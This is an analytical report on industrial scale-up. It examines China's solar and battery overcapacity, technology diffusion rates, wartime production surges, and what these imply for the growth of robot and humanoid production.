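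*Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) suggests that early sales also support later ones by leading carmakers to offer more models. In its simulation, China's electric-car sales without subsidies would have been 4.1 million if lower sales had no effect on battery costs or on the choice of cars. Sales drop to 2.8 million when battery costs fall more slowly because of reduced learning, and to 1.8 million when carmakers also offer fewer models. Subsidies brought adoption forward by about three years. The simulation uses an 18% learning rate, about twice Barwick and colleagues' estimate, so it probably overstates the effect of learning.

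### Lower costs or lower profits?

Lithium-ion cells cost about $9,200 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $78 in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (2026). The IEA reports that average battery prices fell another 8% in 2025. If cell prices fell at the same rate, they reached about $72 that year.

Most of this long fall in prices must reflect lower costs, since no industry could sell at a small fraction of its costs for decades. Recent prices are harder to interpret. CATL, the largest battery maker, had an operating margin of 18% in 2025, so its prices were well above its own costs. But many of the battery industry's suppliers were losing money, including leading makers of cathode materials, whose significant losses since 2023 have helped keep batteries cheap.

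These losses probably explain only a small part of the low price. Cathode materials make up 25–30% of the cost of producing an LFP cell. If cathode makers had to charge 20% more to break even, the cell would cost 5–6% more, which is less than the average fall in battery prices in 2025 alone. In cells that use nickel, manganese and cobalt, cathode materials make up 40–50% of the cost, so the same increase would add 8–10%.

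Higher raw material prices can also raise battery prices, even while manufacturers continue to improve. The price of lithium more than doubled in the year to the start of 2026, although it was still about 70% below its 2022 peak. Battery makers with long-term contracts or their own supplies will face a smaller increase in costs.

Losses had a much larger effect on solar prices. By the end of 2023, panels sold for about 15 cents a watt less than the year's average. A few months later, even the best Chinese plants had costs only 3.5 cents below the 2023 average for China, so lower costs explain at most 3.5 cents of the fall. The other 11.5 cents came from prices going from 9 cents above cost to 2.5 cents below it. A learning curve based on panel prices would count all 15 cents as learning.

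## Why did solar capacity stop growing while battery capacity kept rising?

China's solar manufacturers stopped expanding because they could already make far more panels than they could sell, and prices had fallen below cost. Battery makers had overbuilt too, but demand for grid-storage batteries then grew fast enough to bring many of their idle plants into use. Little evidence suggests that a shortage of machines, builders or materials ended the solar expansion.

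### The price war

Clean Investment Monitor's *Tracking Global Clean Technology Investment*, a Rhodium Group and MIT survey of individual factory projects, estimates that the world invested $100 billion in solar factories in 2023. The IEA's estimate is $80 billion. Most of the money went to China, where local governments had been trying to attract solar firms since the country's 2020 carbon pledge. By the end of 2024, China could make about twice as many modules a year as the world installed that year.

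Prices had collapsed by then. Polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 during 2023 and by another 40% in 2024, CSIS reports. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell a further 25% in 2024. In late 2024 even efficient producers had to spend about 0.69 yuan to make a watt of module capacity, not counting wear on their factories, and the market price dropped below that, according to S&P Ratings (China)'s *China's Photovoltaic Industry* (2026).

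A firm that loses money on its panels may still lose less by making them than by stopping. Suppose materials, energy and wages cost 0.69 yuan a watt, and the factory itself costs another 0.08 yuan whether or not it runs. At a price of 0.72 yuan, a running factory loses 0.05 yuan a watt, while an idle one loses 0.08. Each firm therefore has reason to keep producing, and their combined output keeps the price low.

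A Chinese trade official told 胥 (2026) that at prices below 0.69 yuan, stopping would cost firms less than continuing, but some carried on to win orders and protect their market share (*前三季出货量降12%、金额增7.8%，光伏组件出海低价抢单模式遇拐点？*). S&P Ratings (China) says implicit support from local governments also kept inefficient plants open.

The ten largest solar firms lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA. China's five largest cut their workforces by over 30% that year, and more than 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, sold themselves or left the industry. Of 22 listed Chinese firms in the main stages of solar production, 19 lost money in the first nine months of 2026 (魏, 2026, *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*). Their combined net loss was 31.4 billion yuan, or over $4 billion. By then LONGi, one of the largest, had lost money for twelve quarters in a row.

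Investment in solar factories fell by 69% in two years, to $31 billion in 2025. Solar led a wider fall in Chinese investment in clean-technology factories, from $189 billion in 2023 to $60 billion in 2025. The IEA estimates a smaller decline worldwide, at least through 2024, from nearly $220 billion in 2023 to just under $200 billion. Clean Investment Monitor argues that such estimates can lag because they rely on inflated government figures or carry past trends forward.

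Solar investment fell even further relative to the size of the industry, because there were about twice as many factories by 2025. Investment per gigawatt of existing module capacity fell from about $139 million in 2023 to about $22 million in 2025. At China's building cost of roughly $190 million per gigawatt, $22 million pays for at most 12% growth a year. World module capacity grew by only about 3%, because some of the money went on refits and more expensive plants abroad, and some old plants closed.

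### The government's response

The Chinese government calls this kind of ruinous competition "involution". In November 2024 the industry ministry raised the technical requirements for solar factories to discourage more building. The requirements did not affect existing plants, so later measures aimed to close some of them.

The boldest plan to cut capacity, proposed in mid-2025, was for a fund to buy and retire about a third of China's polysilicon capacity. In December, large producers and the industry association set up a company to do this, with capital of 3 billion yuan. A third of the industry's capacity is about a million tonnes a year, so the company has roughly 3,000 yuan for each tonne of yearly capacity it would retire. Polysilicon sold for around 39,000 yuan a tonne at the end of 2024. Unless the company borrows heavily, it can offer owners less than a tenth of what a year's output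 from their plants would sell for at that price.

From January 2027, mandatory national standards will limit the energy that polysilicon and wafer plants use and set minimum efficiencies for modules. Many in the industry expect about 30% of capacity to fail, according to *开源扩容还是强标出清？* (陆, 2026). But Lü Jinbiao, an adviser to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, says in *对话中国光伏行业协会咨询专家吕锦标* (蔡, 2026) that the latest expansion added over 3 million tonnes of polysilicon capacity, all of it modern, and that the standards would close little of it. The standards may matter more for older cell and module lines.

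Lü would rather have every firm limit its output. If the market needs 1.5 million tonnes and the industry can make 3 million, each plant would run at half capacity, and nobody would sell below cost. In August 2026, eight leading polysilicon producers pledged joint action on pricing (Willis, 2026, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing*). This is close to a cartel, and cartels are hard to maintain because each member gains by producing a little more than its share.

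Polysilicon output rose from about 90,000 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026 to about 117,000 in the third quarter, partly because plants in the south-west produce more in the rainy season, when hydropower is plentiful. By the end of October producers held 587,000 tonnes of unsold stock, enough to meet demand for six and a half months. An industry body expected them to cut output to about 84,000 tonnes in November, against demand of 90,000, but at that rate clearing the stock would take about eight years.

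The government also ended a tax refund that had made solar exports cheaper, cutting it from 13% to 9% and then abolishing it on 1 April 2026. In the first nine months of the year, China exported 181 GW of modules, 12% less than a year earlier, but their value rose 7.8% to $19.6 billion. This implies that the average price rose by 23%, far more than the lost refund can explain. The trade official whom 胥 interviewed described only a slight recovery in prices, so the volume and value figures may not cover quite the same products.

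### Solar output and demand in 2026

China's output fell at every stage of production in the first half of 2026. The figures are CPIA's, from TaiyangNews' *CPIA*.

| Stage | Output, January–June 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 538,000 tonnes | −9.8% |
| Wafers | 293 GW | −7.3% |
| Cells | 260.7 GW | −21.9% |
| Modules | 201.3 GW | −35.1% |

At that pace, module factories would use only 37% of their end-2025 capacity over a full year. That figure overstates the industry's decline, because some panel assembly has moved to factories abroad that still use Chinese wafers and cells.

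The main cause of the fall was a slump in Chinese demand. Developers in China installed 72 GW in the first half of 2026, 66% less than a year earlier. They had rushed to connect projects before guaranteed electricity prices ended on 1 June 2025, and connected over 92 GW in May 2025 alone. New projects now sell their electricity at market prices. Since solar farms all generate most around noon, each new one lowers the price the others receive.

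In Shanxi province, solar power at midday earns only 32% of the benchmark price for coal power, far too little for a project to break even. Tao Ye, an official at the state planning agency's renewable energy centre, gave this figure in *盈利逻辑逆转下的光伏变局，行业拐点何时到来* (李, 2026). He thinks the 2025 rush triggered the slump, but that the loss of expected profit is its main cause. Grids with little room for more solar power have worsened the slump.

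Demand has been nearly flat all year. Developers installed 12 GW a month in the first half, 38.8 GW in the third quarter (12.9 GW a month), and 12.9 GW in October, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). Growth rates have swung widely, including a 38% year-on-year rise in the third quarter, because they compare this year with the rush of early 2025 and the lull that followed.

China's installed base still grew by 16.3% in the year to October, which implies a doubling time of 4.6 years.

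Forecast demand gives manufacturers little reason to build more factories. *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026) reports that JA Solar expects Chinese demand to fall slightly in 2027 because local grids are full. CPIA forecasts that world installations will fall from 664 GW in 2025 to 612 GW in 2026, then rise to 864 GW in 2030. This is average growth of 5.4% a year from 2025 to 2030, a rate at which installations would double in 13 years. Existing module factories can already make far more than 864 GW a year.

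### Why batteries kept growing

China's factories made over 1,240 GWh of lithium-ion cells in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, according to industry ministry figures reported in *上半年全国锂电池总产量同比增长44%* (周, 2026). At that rate, output doubles every 1.9 years. About 785 GWh of the first-half output was for vehicles, 420 GWh for storing electricity and 40 GWh for consumer electronics.

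Thakore (2026), in *EV and battery market outlook 2026*, puts the growth slightly higher, at 52%, and attributes it to fuller use of existing plants. Only one firm, EVE, announced a major expansion in those six months. But the existing plants include those that opened during 2025, when China's capacity grew by about 25%. At constant utilisation, output would have grown by the same percentage. Higher utilisation explains the remaining increase of about 15%.

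The ministry's figures imply that China's battery factories ran at about 77% of capacity in early 2026, up from about 66% a year earlier. Deployment figures understate how heavily the factories were used in 2025. China must have made at least 1.7 TWh of cells that year, unless output fell in the second half. That is about as much as the world deployed, so many cells were probably still in warehouses or unfinished projects.

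Demand for storage batteries kept battery capacity growing. Chinese firms sold 1,912 GWh of vehicle and storage batteries in the first ten months of 2026, up 55%, according to 每日经济新闻's *10月我国动力和储能电池销量环比增长3.4% 同比增长38.8%* (2026). Sales for vehicles rose 37%, while sales for storage more than doubled. Storage batteries made up just over a third of the total but about half of the increase.

Some of this demand comes from the same crowded grids that hurt solar. When midday electricity is very cheap, the owner of a large battery can charge it then and sell the power in the evening. Canadian Solar, a panel maker, now earns more from storage than from panels. Thakore also names AI data centres as a major source of demand. Battery makers can also switch production from one market to another as demand changes, while solar factories have no comparable second market. According to Clean Investment Monitor,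 nine American projects with nearly a quarter of the country's operating capacity have shifted some production from car batteries to storage.

Battery makers also have more money to invest. The IEA reports that Chinese battery makers are still profitable on average, although a few firms earn most of the profit.

Battery makers can raise output by filling idle plants only until those plants are full. China made 238 GWh of vehicle and storage batteries in September 2026, according to 中新经纬's *前9月我国动力和储能电池累计产量同比增长63.4%* (2026). At that rate, a year's output would equal about 89% of the capacity that existed at the end of 2025. New plants have opened since, so actual utilisation was lower, but the better factories can't have much spare capacity left. Growth may already be slowing. The statistics bureau's measure of lithium-ion battery output was up 30% in October, according to 新华网's *10月份我国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*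 (2026).

Further growth will need new factories, but investment in battery manufacturing has fallen too. Worldwide, it dropped 43%, from a peak of $98 billion in 2023 to about $56 billion in 2025. At the 2022 to 2024 average of $107 million per GWh, $56 billion would buy about 520 GWh, or 13% of world capacity. It probably buys more in China, where plants are cheaper. Still, the rapid growth in battery capacity in 2025 partly reflects money firms committed earlier, and capacity growth could slow just as the idle plants reach full use.

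Firms may overbuild again. Clean Investment Monitor calculates that if they complete every announced project, China will have 2.7 to 4 times as much battery capacity in 2030 as it needs at home. This is an upper limit, because many of those projects lack firm construction plans.

### Was demand the limit, or were the last doublings waste?

Liu Hanyuan, chairman of the solar manufacturer Tongwei, thinks the industry is held back by too little grid capacity rather than too many factories. He said that forced closures would waste a great deal of wealth, and that demand could recover within six months if storage and better use of power lines let the grid take more solar electricity. Liu has an obvious interest in this view, since Tongwei is a leading polysilicon maker and forced closures could include its plants.

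There is better evidence that solar factories could have kept growing. Firms stopped expanding only when they couldn't sell the panels, and the suppliers of their machines are now short of work. Net profit at Maiwei, which makes solar production equipment, fell from 134 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026 to 34 million in the third. If a shortage of machines had stopped the expansion, equipment makers should still have had customers waiting.

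On this reading, the benchmark understates how fast production can physically grow. Solar capacity doubled every 1.7 years during the 2020–2023 boom, so the physical limit must be at least that fast. An industry whose customers wanted everything it could make might therefore double its capacity faster than every two to three years.

Solar manufacturers sold panels below cost and still couldn't find enough buyers, because a panel is of little use without a grid connection or a battery. Demand for any product can stall this way if the supply of whatever people need in order to use it grows more slowly. The boom also depended on investors who expected the panels to sell. They might not have paid for still faster growth, even if builders could have achieved it.

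One could instead argue that a sound forecast should ignore the last doublings of solar manufacturing capacity, because nobody needed the factories. Industry surveys show factories running at only 50–70% of capacity across the main stages of production. JA Solar's chief technology officer expects a third to a half of the industry's capacity to need upgrading under the new standards.

The world made 694 GW of solar modules in 2025. Factories running at 85% of capacity could have made them with roughly 816 GW of capacity instead of 1,430 GW. Counting only those 816 GW, capacity doubled every 3.3 years from 2010, compared with 2.8 years on the official total. This overstates the correction because it removes idle capacity from the 2025 figure but not from the 2010 figure, even though 39% of capacity was already idle then. Output, which excludes idle capacity, doubled every 3.0 years from 2010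 to 2025. If output in 2026 matches CPIA's forecast of 612 GW of installations, the doubling time since 2010 rises to 3.3 years.

Leaving out the waste lengthens the long-run benchmark doubling time from just under three years to just over three. It matters much more when extrapolating from the boom. Output kept pace with capacity during the three boom years, but over the six years to 2026 it would double only every 3.4 years.

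The waste was also fairly cheap. At Chinese building costs, the surplus 614 GW of capacity cost about $117 billion, roughly a quarter of what the world spent on installing solar power in 2025. Society might accept that price for a product it badly wanted, though the firms that lost money would be less willing to do so again. Idle factories can also become useful later, as battery factories did when demand for storage rose sharply.

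Weak demand better explains why solar growth stopped, since polysilicon producers are idling modern plants as well as old ones. The boom is therefore a guide to how fast firms can build when they are confident of selling their output, and firms in most industries can't be that confident for long. A doubling time of about three years is safer than two for forecasting how much an industry will deliver.

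## Are solar panels and batteries typical of industries that scale up?

Solar panels and batteries grew faster than most products that reach a mass market. Some digital technologies have matched them, and several wartime industries grew much faster for a few years. Solar panels and batteries are easy to scale because factories can make huge numbers of small, nearly identical units. That explains only part of their growth, since factories outside China have struggled to make the same products as cheaply or without Chinese parts.

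### A benchmark picked from the winners

Forecasters chose solar panels and batteries as a benchmark after both had succeeded, and the choice would have been less obvious in advance. Biomass power, which burns organic waste, also looked promising, but its costs stayed high and it spread slowly, as IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) notes. If biomass had grown quickly instead, forecasters might now be using it as the benchmark.

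Using the fastest-growing industry as a benchmark exaggerates how fast the next one is likely to grow. Suppose ten new industries each have expected growth of 15% a year, and luck makes their actual growth rates vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. On average, the fastest of the ten will grow by about 30% a year and double every 2.6 years. An eleventh industry with the same prospects would still have expected growth of 15% a year, which means doubling in about five years.

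Forecasts of robot production usually assume that the robots work and that many people want them, so it is reasonable to leave failed products out of the comparison. Leaving out products that succeeded but grew slowly is harder to justify.

One alternative is to use several comparisons, chosen for their technical resemblance. *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050* does this for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It uses liquefied natural gas as a slow case, ammonia production as a medium one and wind power as a fast one. Its forecasts for 2050 vary widely depending on which of the three is used.

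### How fast do technologies usually spread?

The Historical Adoption of Technologies dataset (HATCH), which Gregory Nemet and other researchers compiled, covers more than 200 technologies, from canals to podcasts. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, used the 130 with enough national data. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each technology's record in each country:

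adoption = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the level at which adoption stops growing, *t*₀ is the year it reaches half that level, and *k* measures how steep the curve is. At first, adoption grows almost exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / *k* years. The proportional growth rate then falls, reaching half its initial value at *t*₀.

The median *k* was 0.16, which gives an early doubling time of 4.3 years. The next table shows early doubling times for several types of technology, calculated from the researchers' results.

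| Type of technology | Fastest quarter | Median | Slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | under 2.0 years | 2.7 years | over 3.3 years |
| Energy supply | under 1.5 | 2.7 | over 5.3 |
| Food and health | under 1.7 | 3.5 | over 5.8 |
| Appliances | under 3.2 | 5.3 | over 7.7 |
| Transport | under 4.3 | 5.8 | over 7.7 |
| Infrastructure | under 6.3 | 8.7 | over 14 |

A doubling time of two to three years would be ordinary for a digital technology or a new energy source, but it would put an appliance or a vehicle in the fastest quarter of its group.

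The table understates how unusual solar and batteries were, because it covers only the start of each technology's growth curve. The solar and battery benchmark is an average over 15 years, by the end of which both industries were very large. The median technology took 27.5 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its final level, doubling only every 8.7 years on average. Robotic arms doubled about every eight years over the same part of their curve, which is close to typical.

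*Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares worldwide growth rates for 181 technologies. The world's installed base of solar panels grew by 36% a year between 1975 and 2018, doubling every 2.3 years. The paper places growth of roughly this speed at the high end of the historical record. Lithium-ion battery storage grew by more than 86% a year, doubling in little over a year. Among the technologies the paper names, only internet traffic also grew that fast.

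These rankings depend on the measure. Mobile phones are among the technologies that grew by more than 57% a year, but Nemet and colleagues use them as an example of medium-paced growth when comparing progress in the first 25 years after launch. Their fast example is disc brakes for cars, and their slow one is hydroelectric power.

HATCH has three weaknesses as a guide to factory growth. It mostly tracks adoption rather than production, and a country can adopt solar power quickly by importing every panel. It also includes only technologies that reached the market and left public records, so it is a sample of successes, though a much broader one than solar and batteries. Finally, Greene and colleagues dropped every curve with a *k* above 1, which they considered implausibly fast, so their results can't show how often extreme growth occurs.

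Newer technologies in the dataset spread faster. The trend implies an early doubling time of about seven years for a technology first sold in 1743 and just over one year for one first sold in 2011. If the trend is real, growth as fast as that of solar panels and batteries may be less exceptional for products launched now. But some of the trend may reflect which technologies get recorded. A slow technology from the nineteenth century has had time to become important, while a slow one that is only 15 years old may still be too small to track.

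### Small units, made many times

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) argues that technologies spread faster when they come in small, cheap units. The Energy Institute's *Smaller solutions needed for progress towards UK emissions targets* lists solar panels and storage batteries among the examples. Technologies such as nuclear power stations, which cost billions each, are at the other extreme.

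Small units help an industry scale up in several ways. More people can afford one, and a bad design wastes less money. Small products also tend to wear out sooner, so buyers replace them with newer versions. Most importantly, manufacturers get more practice. One large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about a gigawatt, while a gigawatt of solar takes at least two million panels. Going from the first unit to a thousand gigawatts therefore takes about ten doublings of cumulative output for reactors and about 31 for panels. If each doubling cut costs by the same percentage, panels would get about three times as many cuts.

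Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by comparing the unit cost of energy technologies with the time each took to go from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but unit cost explained only 22% of the variation. Unit size explained 33% of the variation in learning rates. Across 350 power projects, cost overruns tended to get worse as hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants got bigger. A bigger solar farm mostly has more copies of the same parts, and overruns at solar and wind farms tended to shrink with size.

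The same is true of many solar and battery factories, which firms can enlarge by installing more of the same machines. This matters because the theory is about how products spread, while the benchmark is about how factory capacity grows. A small product made in a single enormous, custom-built plant might spread quickly at first, until the plant reached its capacity.

Cars are a clear exception to the theory that smaller units spread faster. Although fairly small, they took longer to spread than any other technology in Wilson and colleagues' comparison, because countries had to build roads and reorganise daily life around them. Solar power had an easier start because it could use existing electricity grids, but its growth in China slowed when those grids ran out of spare capacity.

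### Simple designs that work anywhere

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) offers a different explanation, based on how quickly the costs of 12 low-carbon technologies fell. It sorts technologies by how complex their design is and how much they need customising for each location or user. Costs should fall fastest for simple, standardised technologies.

Complexity here depends more on how the parts affect one another than on how many there are. In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested asking whether changing one part means changing others. A phone still works with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers redesign the rest of it. Engineers can't fully test a very complex design in a laboratory, so they have to build it, see what goes wrong and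 wait until the next project to fix it.

Customisation slows learning because lessons from one site may not apply at the next. For example, a biomass plant must suit the local fuel, and a retrofit must suit the building.

Malhotra and Schmidt classify solar panels as simple and standardised, the most favourable combination. A panel in India looks much like one in Switzerland. Cars and wind turbines are moderately complex, and nuclear plants are complex and customised. Schmidt describes car batteries as relatively standardised, although they use several chemistries. By his test, a battery cell is probably less simple than a panel, since a new electrode material often requires a different electrolyte and changes to the production process.

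Schmidt also told Roberts about unpublished research suggesting that costs fall fastest when a simple product has a fairly complicated production process. Making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, and each can be improved. A stone axe is also simple, but making one takes so few steps that there is little to improve.

The theory has its own selection problem, because Malhotra and Schmidt developed it to explain cost differences that researchers had already observed, and they placed technologies in the grid by judgement. The theory also concerns falling costs, which were only one reason solar and batteries grew.

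#### A broader test

Greene and colleagues' study is a better test of both theories, because it covers many technologies outside the energy sector. Their results support Malhotra and Schmidt's two factors when each is taken separately. The median early doubling time was 3.6 years for simple technologies and 5.8 for complex ones, and 3.6 years for standardised technologies and 6.3 for customised ones. They found no significant additional effect from combining the two factors.

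Small, cheap units also spread faster, but size and price explained only 7% of the variation in speed. Greene and colleagues found no such relationship among products bought mainly by firms. Small units may therefore have only a weak advantage in industrial equipment, whose buyers can usually afford large purchases.

No combination of the product and country characteristics tested explained more than 32% of the variation. Small, simple and standardised products are more likely to grow fast, but these characteristics predict doubling times poorly.

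### The same products made outside China

How well solar and battery factories expand seems to depend on the country as well as the product. Northvolt, a Swedish start-up that was Europe's best-known attempt to rival Asian battery makers, went bankrupt in March 2025 after failing to get its first large factory close to full output. One bankruptcy is weak evidence about a whole continent, especially since dozens of Chinese solar firms have also failed, but wider figures also suggest that batteries are harder to make outside East Asia.

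Battery capacity grew faster outside China than inside it in 2025, but Asian firms were often behind that growth. The IEA reports that Chinese, Korean and Japanese companies supply nearly all the battery cells used worldwide. Chinese-owned Envision AESC, for example, owns one of the new plants, in Sunderland, England. An experienced manufacturer can apparently take much of its expertise abroad, while a new local firm has to develop its own.

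Growth in capacity has not made the new factories competitive. In 2022 battery packs were 20% cheaper in China than in North America and 25% cheaper than in Europe. By 2025 the gaps had widened to 30% and 35%. LG Energy Solution, a Korean company that has invested heavily in American factories, made an operating profit of over $400 million in 2024, but would have lost about $650 million without American tax credits. Such factories can expand quickly as long as a government supports them.

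Solar manufacturing outside China depends even more on Chinese suppliers. India's module assembly plants rely heavily on Chinese components, and China makes more than 99% of the world's wafers and polysilicon, according to Pitt and colleagues.

Foreign factories have also depended on access to a few rich markets. In the third quarter of 2025, 99% of India's module exports went to the United States. After American tariffs rose, India's exports fell by 80% in two quarters. The United States had already imposed duties of up to 3,400% on solar products from Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Cambodia. Within a year, closures and cancellations removed 29 GW of existing and planned module capacity in those four countries, nearly 40% of their total. Chinese manufacturers once depended on European buyers, but when European demand fell, their government created a large market at home.

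The nature of the product therefore explains why final assembly can grow quickly in many countries, but only China has expanded the whole supply chain at the benchmark's pace while keeping costs low enough to compete without tariff protection. A forecast for a country with few suppliers should assume either slower growth or access to imported parts.

### When demand suddenly jumps

Solar panel and battery production grew mostly in peacetime, when firms had to find paying customers. To see what happens when demand surges, Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after six shocks, most of them caused by the Second World War or the war in Ukraine. The first two columns of figures below show each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's. The last two are calculated from the first two.

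| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
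| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

FPV (first-person-view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera.

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Four of the six cases fall within that range, while rubber is far above it and drones are below it.

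Leaving out rubber is reasonable because the American synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing. Leaving out drones is harder to justify, because they are the only case that uses electric motors, batteries and modern electronics, as robots do. However, the drone figures are worldwide and include countries the war hardly affected, so they probably understate the acceleration in Ukraine. Drone makers there started in small workshops, and production of first-person-view (FPV) drones grew to over two million a year.

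Including all six cases makes the range much less useful. For an industry that had been doubling every three years, a shock of 1.4 to 2.2 would shorten the doubling time to 8 to 15 months. The range from all six cases would put it between 5 and 20 months.

The factor also depends heavily on what counts as "before". American tank production was already growing 2.57-fold a year, so mobilisation had probably begun, and the ratio of 1.7 understates the difference between peace and war. For rubber and shells, the starting point was zero growth. The growth rates after the shock are easier to interpret than the ratios, and range from 32% to 365% a year.

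World solar module output grew by 51% a year during the 2020–2023 boom, up from 23% a year before it. The ratio of the annual growth factors is 1.2 (1.51/1.23), which is about the same as for drones and well below most of the wartime cases, despite the rush to invest. Solar output still grew faster during its boom than drone production did after the shock.

#### Is war or peace the better guide?

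The case for using wartime growth is that robots able to do most manual work could create more demand than any of these shocks. Manufacturers would have strong reasons to spend whatever it took to remove each bottleneck. But Denain and Rivière point out that wartime governments can order whole industries to change what they make. Car companies converted their plants to build military vehicles, and the government bought the output.

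Converting existing factories gives a fast start that can't be repeated. Once the car plants are making tanks, further growth requires new buildings and machines, as it did for solar. Wartime growth rates are also implausible over longer periods, since at 2.8-fold a year, output would grow about 30,000-fold in a decade.

*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* recommends using different comparisons for different phases of growth. In the first phase, firms are still testing and refining a technology. This phase typically ends when the technology reaches 0.1–2.5% of its eventual market. Growth then accelerates, and later steadies as resources run short or opposition increases. By this reasoning, no single case can serve as a guide to a product's growth from its first thousand units to its first billion.

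Wartime production is the better guide to how much output could rise in the first two or three years after a breakthrough, if the product already works, suitable factories can be converted, and someone guarantees to buy everything they make. Solar panels and batteries are better for forecasting a decade or more of growth in an industry that has to build its own factories and find willing customers. Without a guaranteed buyer, growth may resemble the solar boom more than American tank production in the 1940s, even in the first few years.

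## How do robots compare with solar panels and batteries as products to scale?

A humanoid is harder to scale up than a solar panel or a battery cell. It has many more moving parts, manufacturers haven't settled on a design, and few buyers have productive work for it yet. Even so, humanoid production is doubling about every six months, largely because it started from almost nothing. Production of robots that firms already make in large numbers is growing at roughly the pace of the solar and battery benchmark, or more slowly. As long as people run the factories, a shortage of precision parts will probably limit humanoid production before a shortage of assembly plants does.

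### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output for five kinds of robot, with doubling times based on the trend since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

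Output of drones and wheeled robots doubles about as fast as solar module output did over the long run. Robot makers can therefore sustain that pace at large volumes, although most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which are much simpler than humanoids.

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids, because buyers use the four-legged ones for inspection and security. Chinese firms, led by Unitree, have cut prices to over 90% below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics, and a basic model now costs about $1,600.

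Annual installations of industrial robots, mostly arms, have grown in bursts. Regional figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, add up to about 390,000 installations in 2017 and 540,000 in 2024 (*Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, 2025). Almost all of that increase came in 2021. Installations rose 11% in 2025, to over 600,000, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). IFR expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a growth rate that would double annual installations in ten years.

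Chinese production is growing much faster. Output of industrial robots rose 29.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026), and 26% in October, according to 新华网. At those rates it would double every 2.7 to 3 years, within the benchmark's range. Yet IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5–10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Output can outgrow the home market if Chinese firms export more or replace foreign suppliers, who still had 45% of the market in 2025. The official statistics may also include machines that IFR leaves out.

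China's installed base of factory robots doubled from one million in 2021 to two million in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Annual world installations barely rose over those years, so using the growth of the installed base to estimate growth in production would have greatly overstated it.

#### How many humanoids?

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts from two research firms, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 22,000 from Counterpoint. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a count of nearly 25,000 from a third firm, IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese industry committee's figure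 of over 40,000 from China alone.

Confusion between robots built, shipped and sold can't explain such a wide gap. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, a difference of less than 10% (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The trackers may instead disagree about whether, for example, a robot with arms and a head but wheels instead of legs counts as a humanoid.

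IDC's and Counterpoint's growth rates agree more closely than their totals. IDC's count rose 432% in a year, doubling every five months, and Counterpoint's rose nearly 300%, doubling every six months. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

IDC expects firms to ship more than 750,000 humanoid robots in 2030. By IDC's count, they were shipping about 50,000 a year in early 2026, so shipments would have to double about every 13 months to reach that total. That would be much slower than the current pace of growth, but still about twice as fast as the solar and battery benchmark.

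### Why the starting point matters

Making a million robots a year would be a large industry, though still small next to car manufacturing, which produces roughly 90 million cars a year. The table shows how long each type of robot would take to reach a million a year from its 2025 output.

| Type | Doublings needed | Years at 2.5 years per doubling | Years at its own recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
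| Humanoids | 6.0 | 15 | 3 |
| Four-legged robots | 3.6 | 9 | 3 |
| Robotic arms | 0.8 | 2 | 7 |

Under the benchmark, robot arms would reach a given size first and humanoids last, but under current trends arms would be last. One industry's growth rate is therefore little help in predicting when another will reach a given size, unless the forecaster also knows the second industry's starting size.

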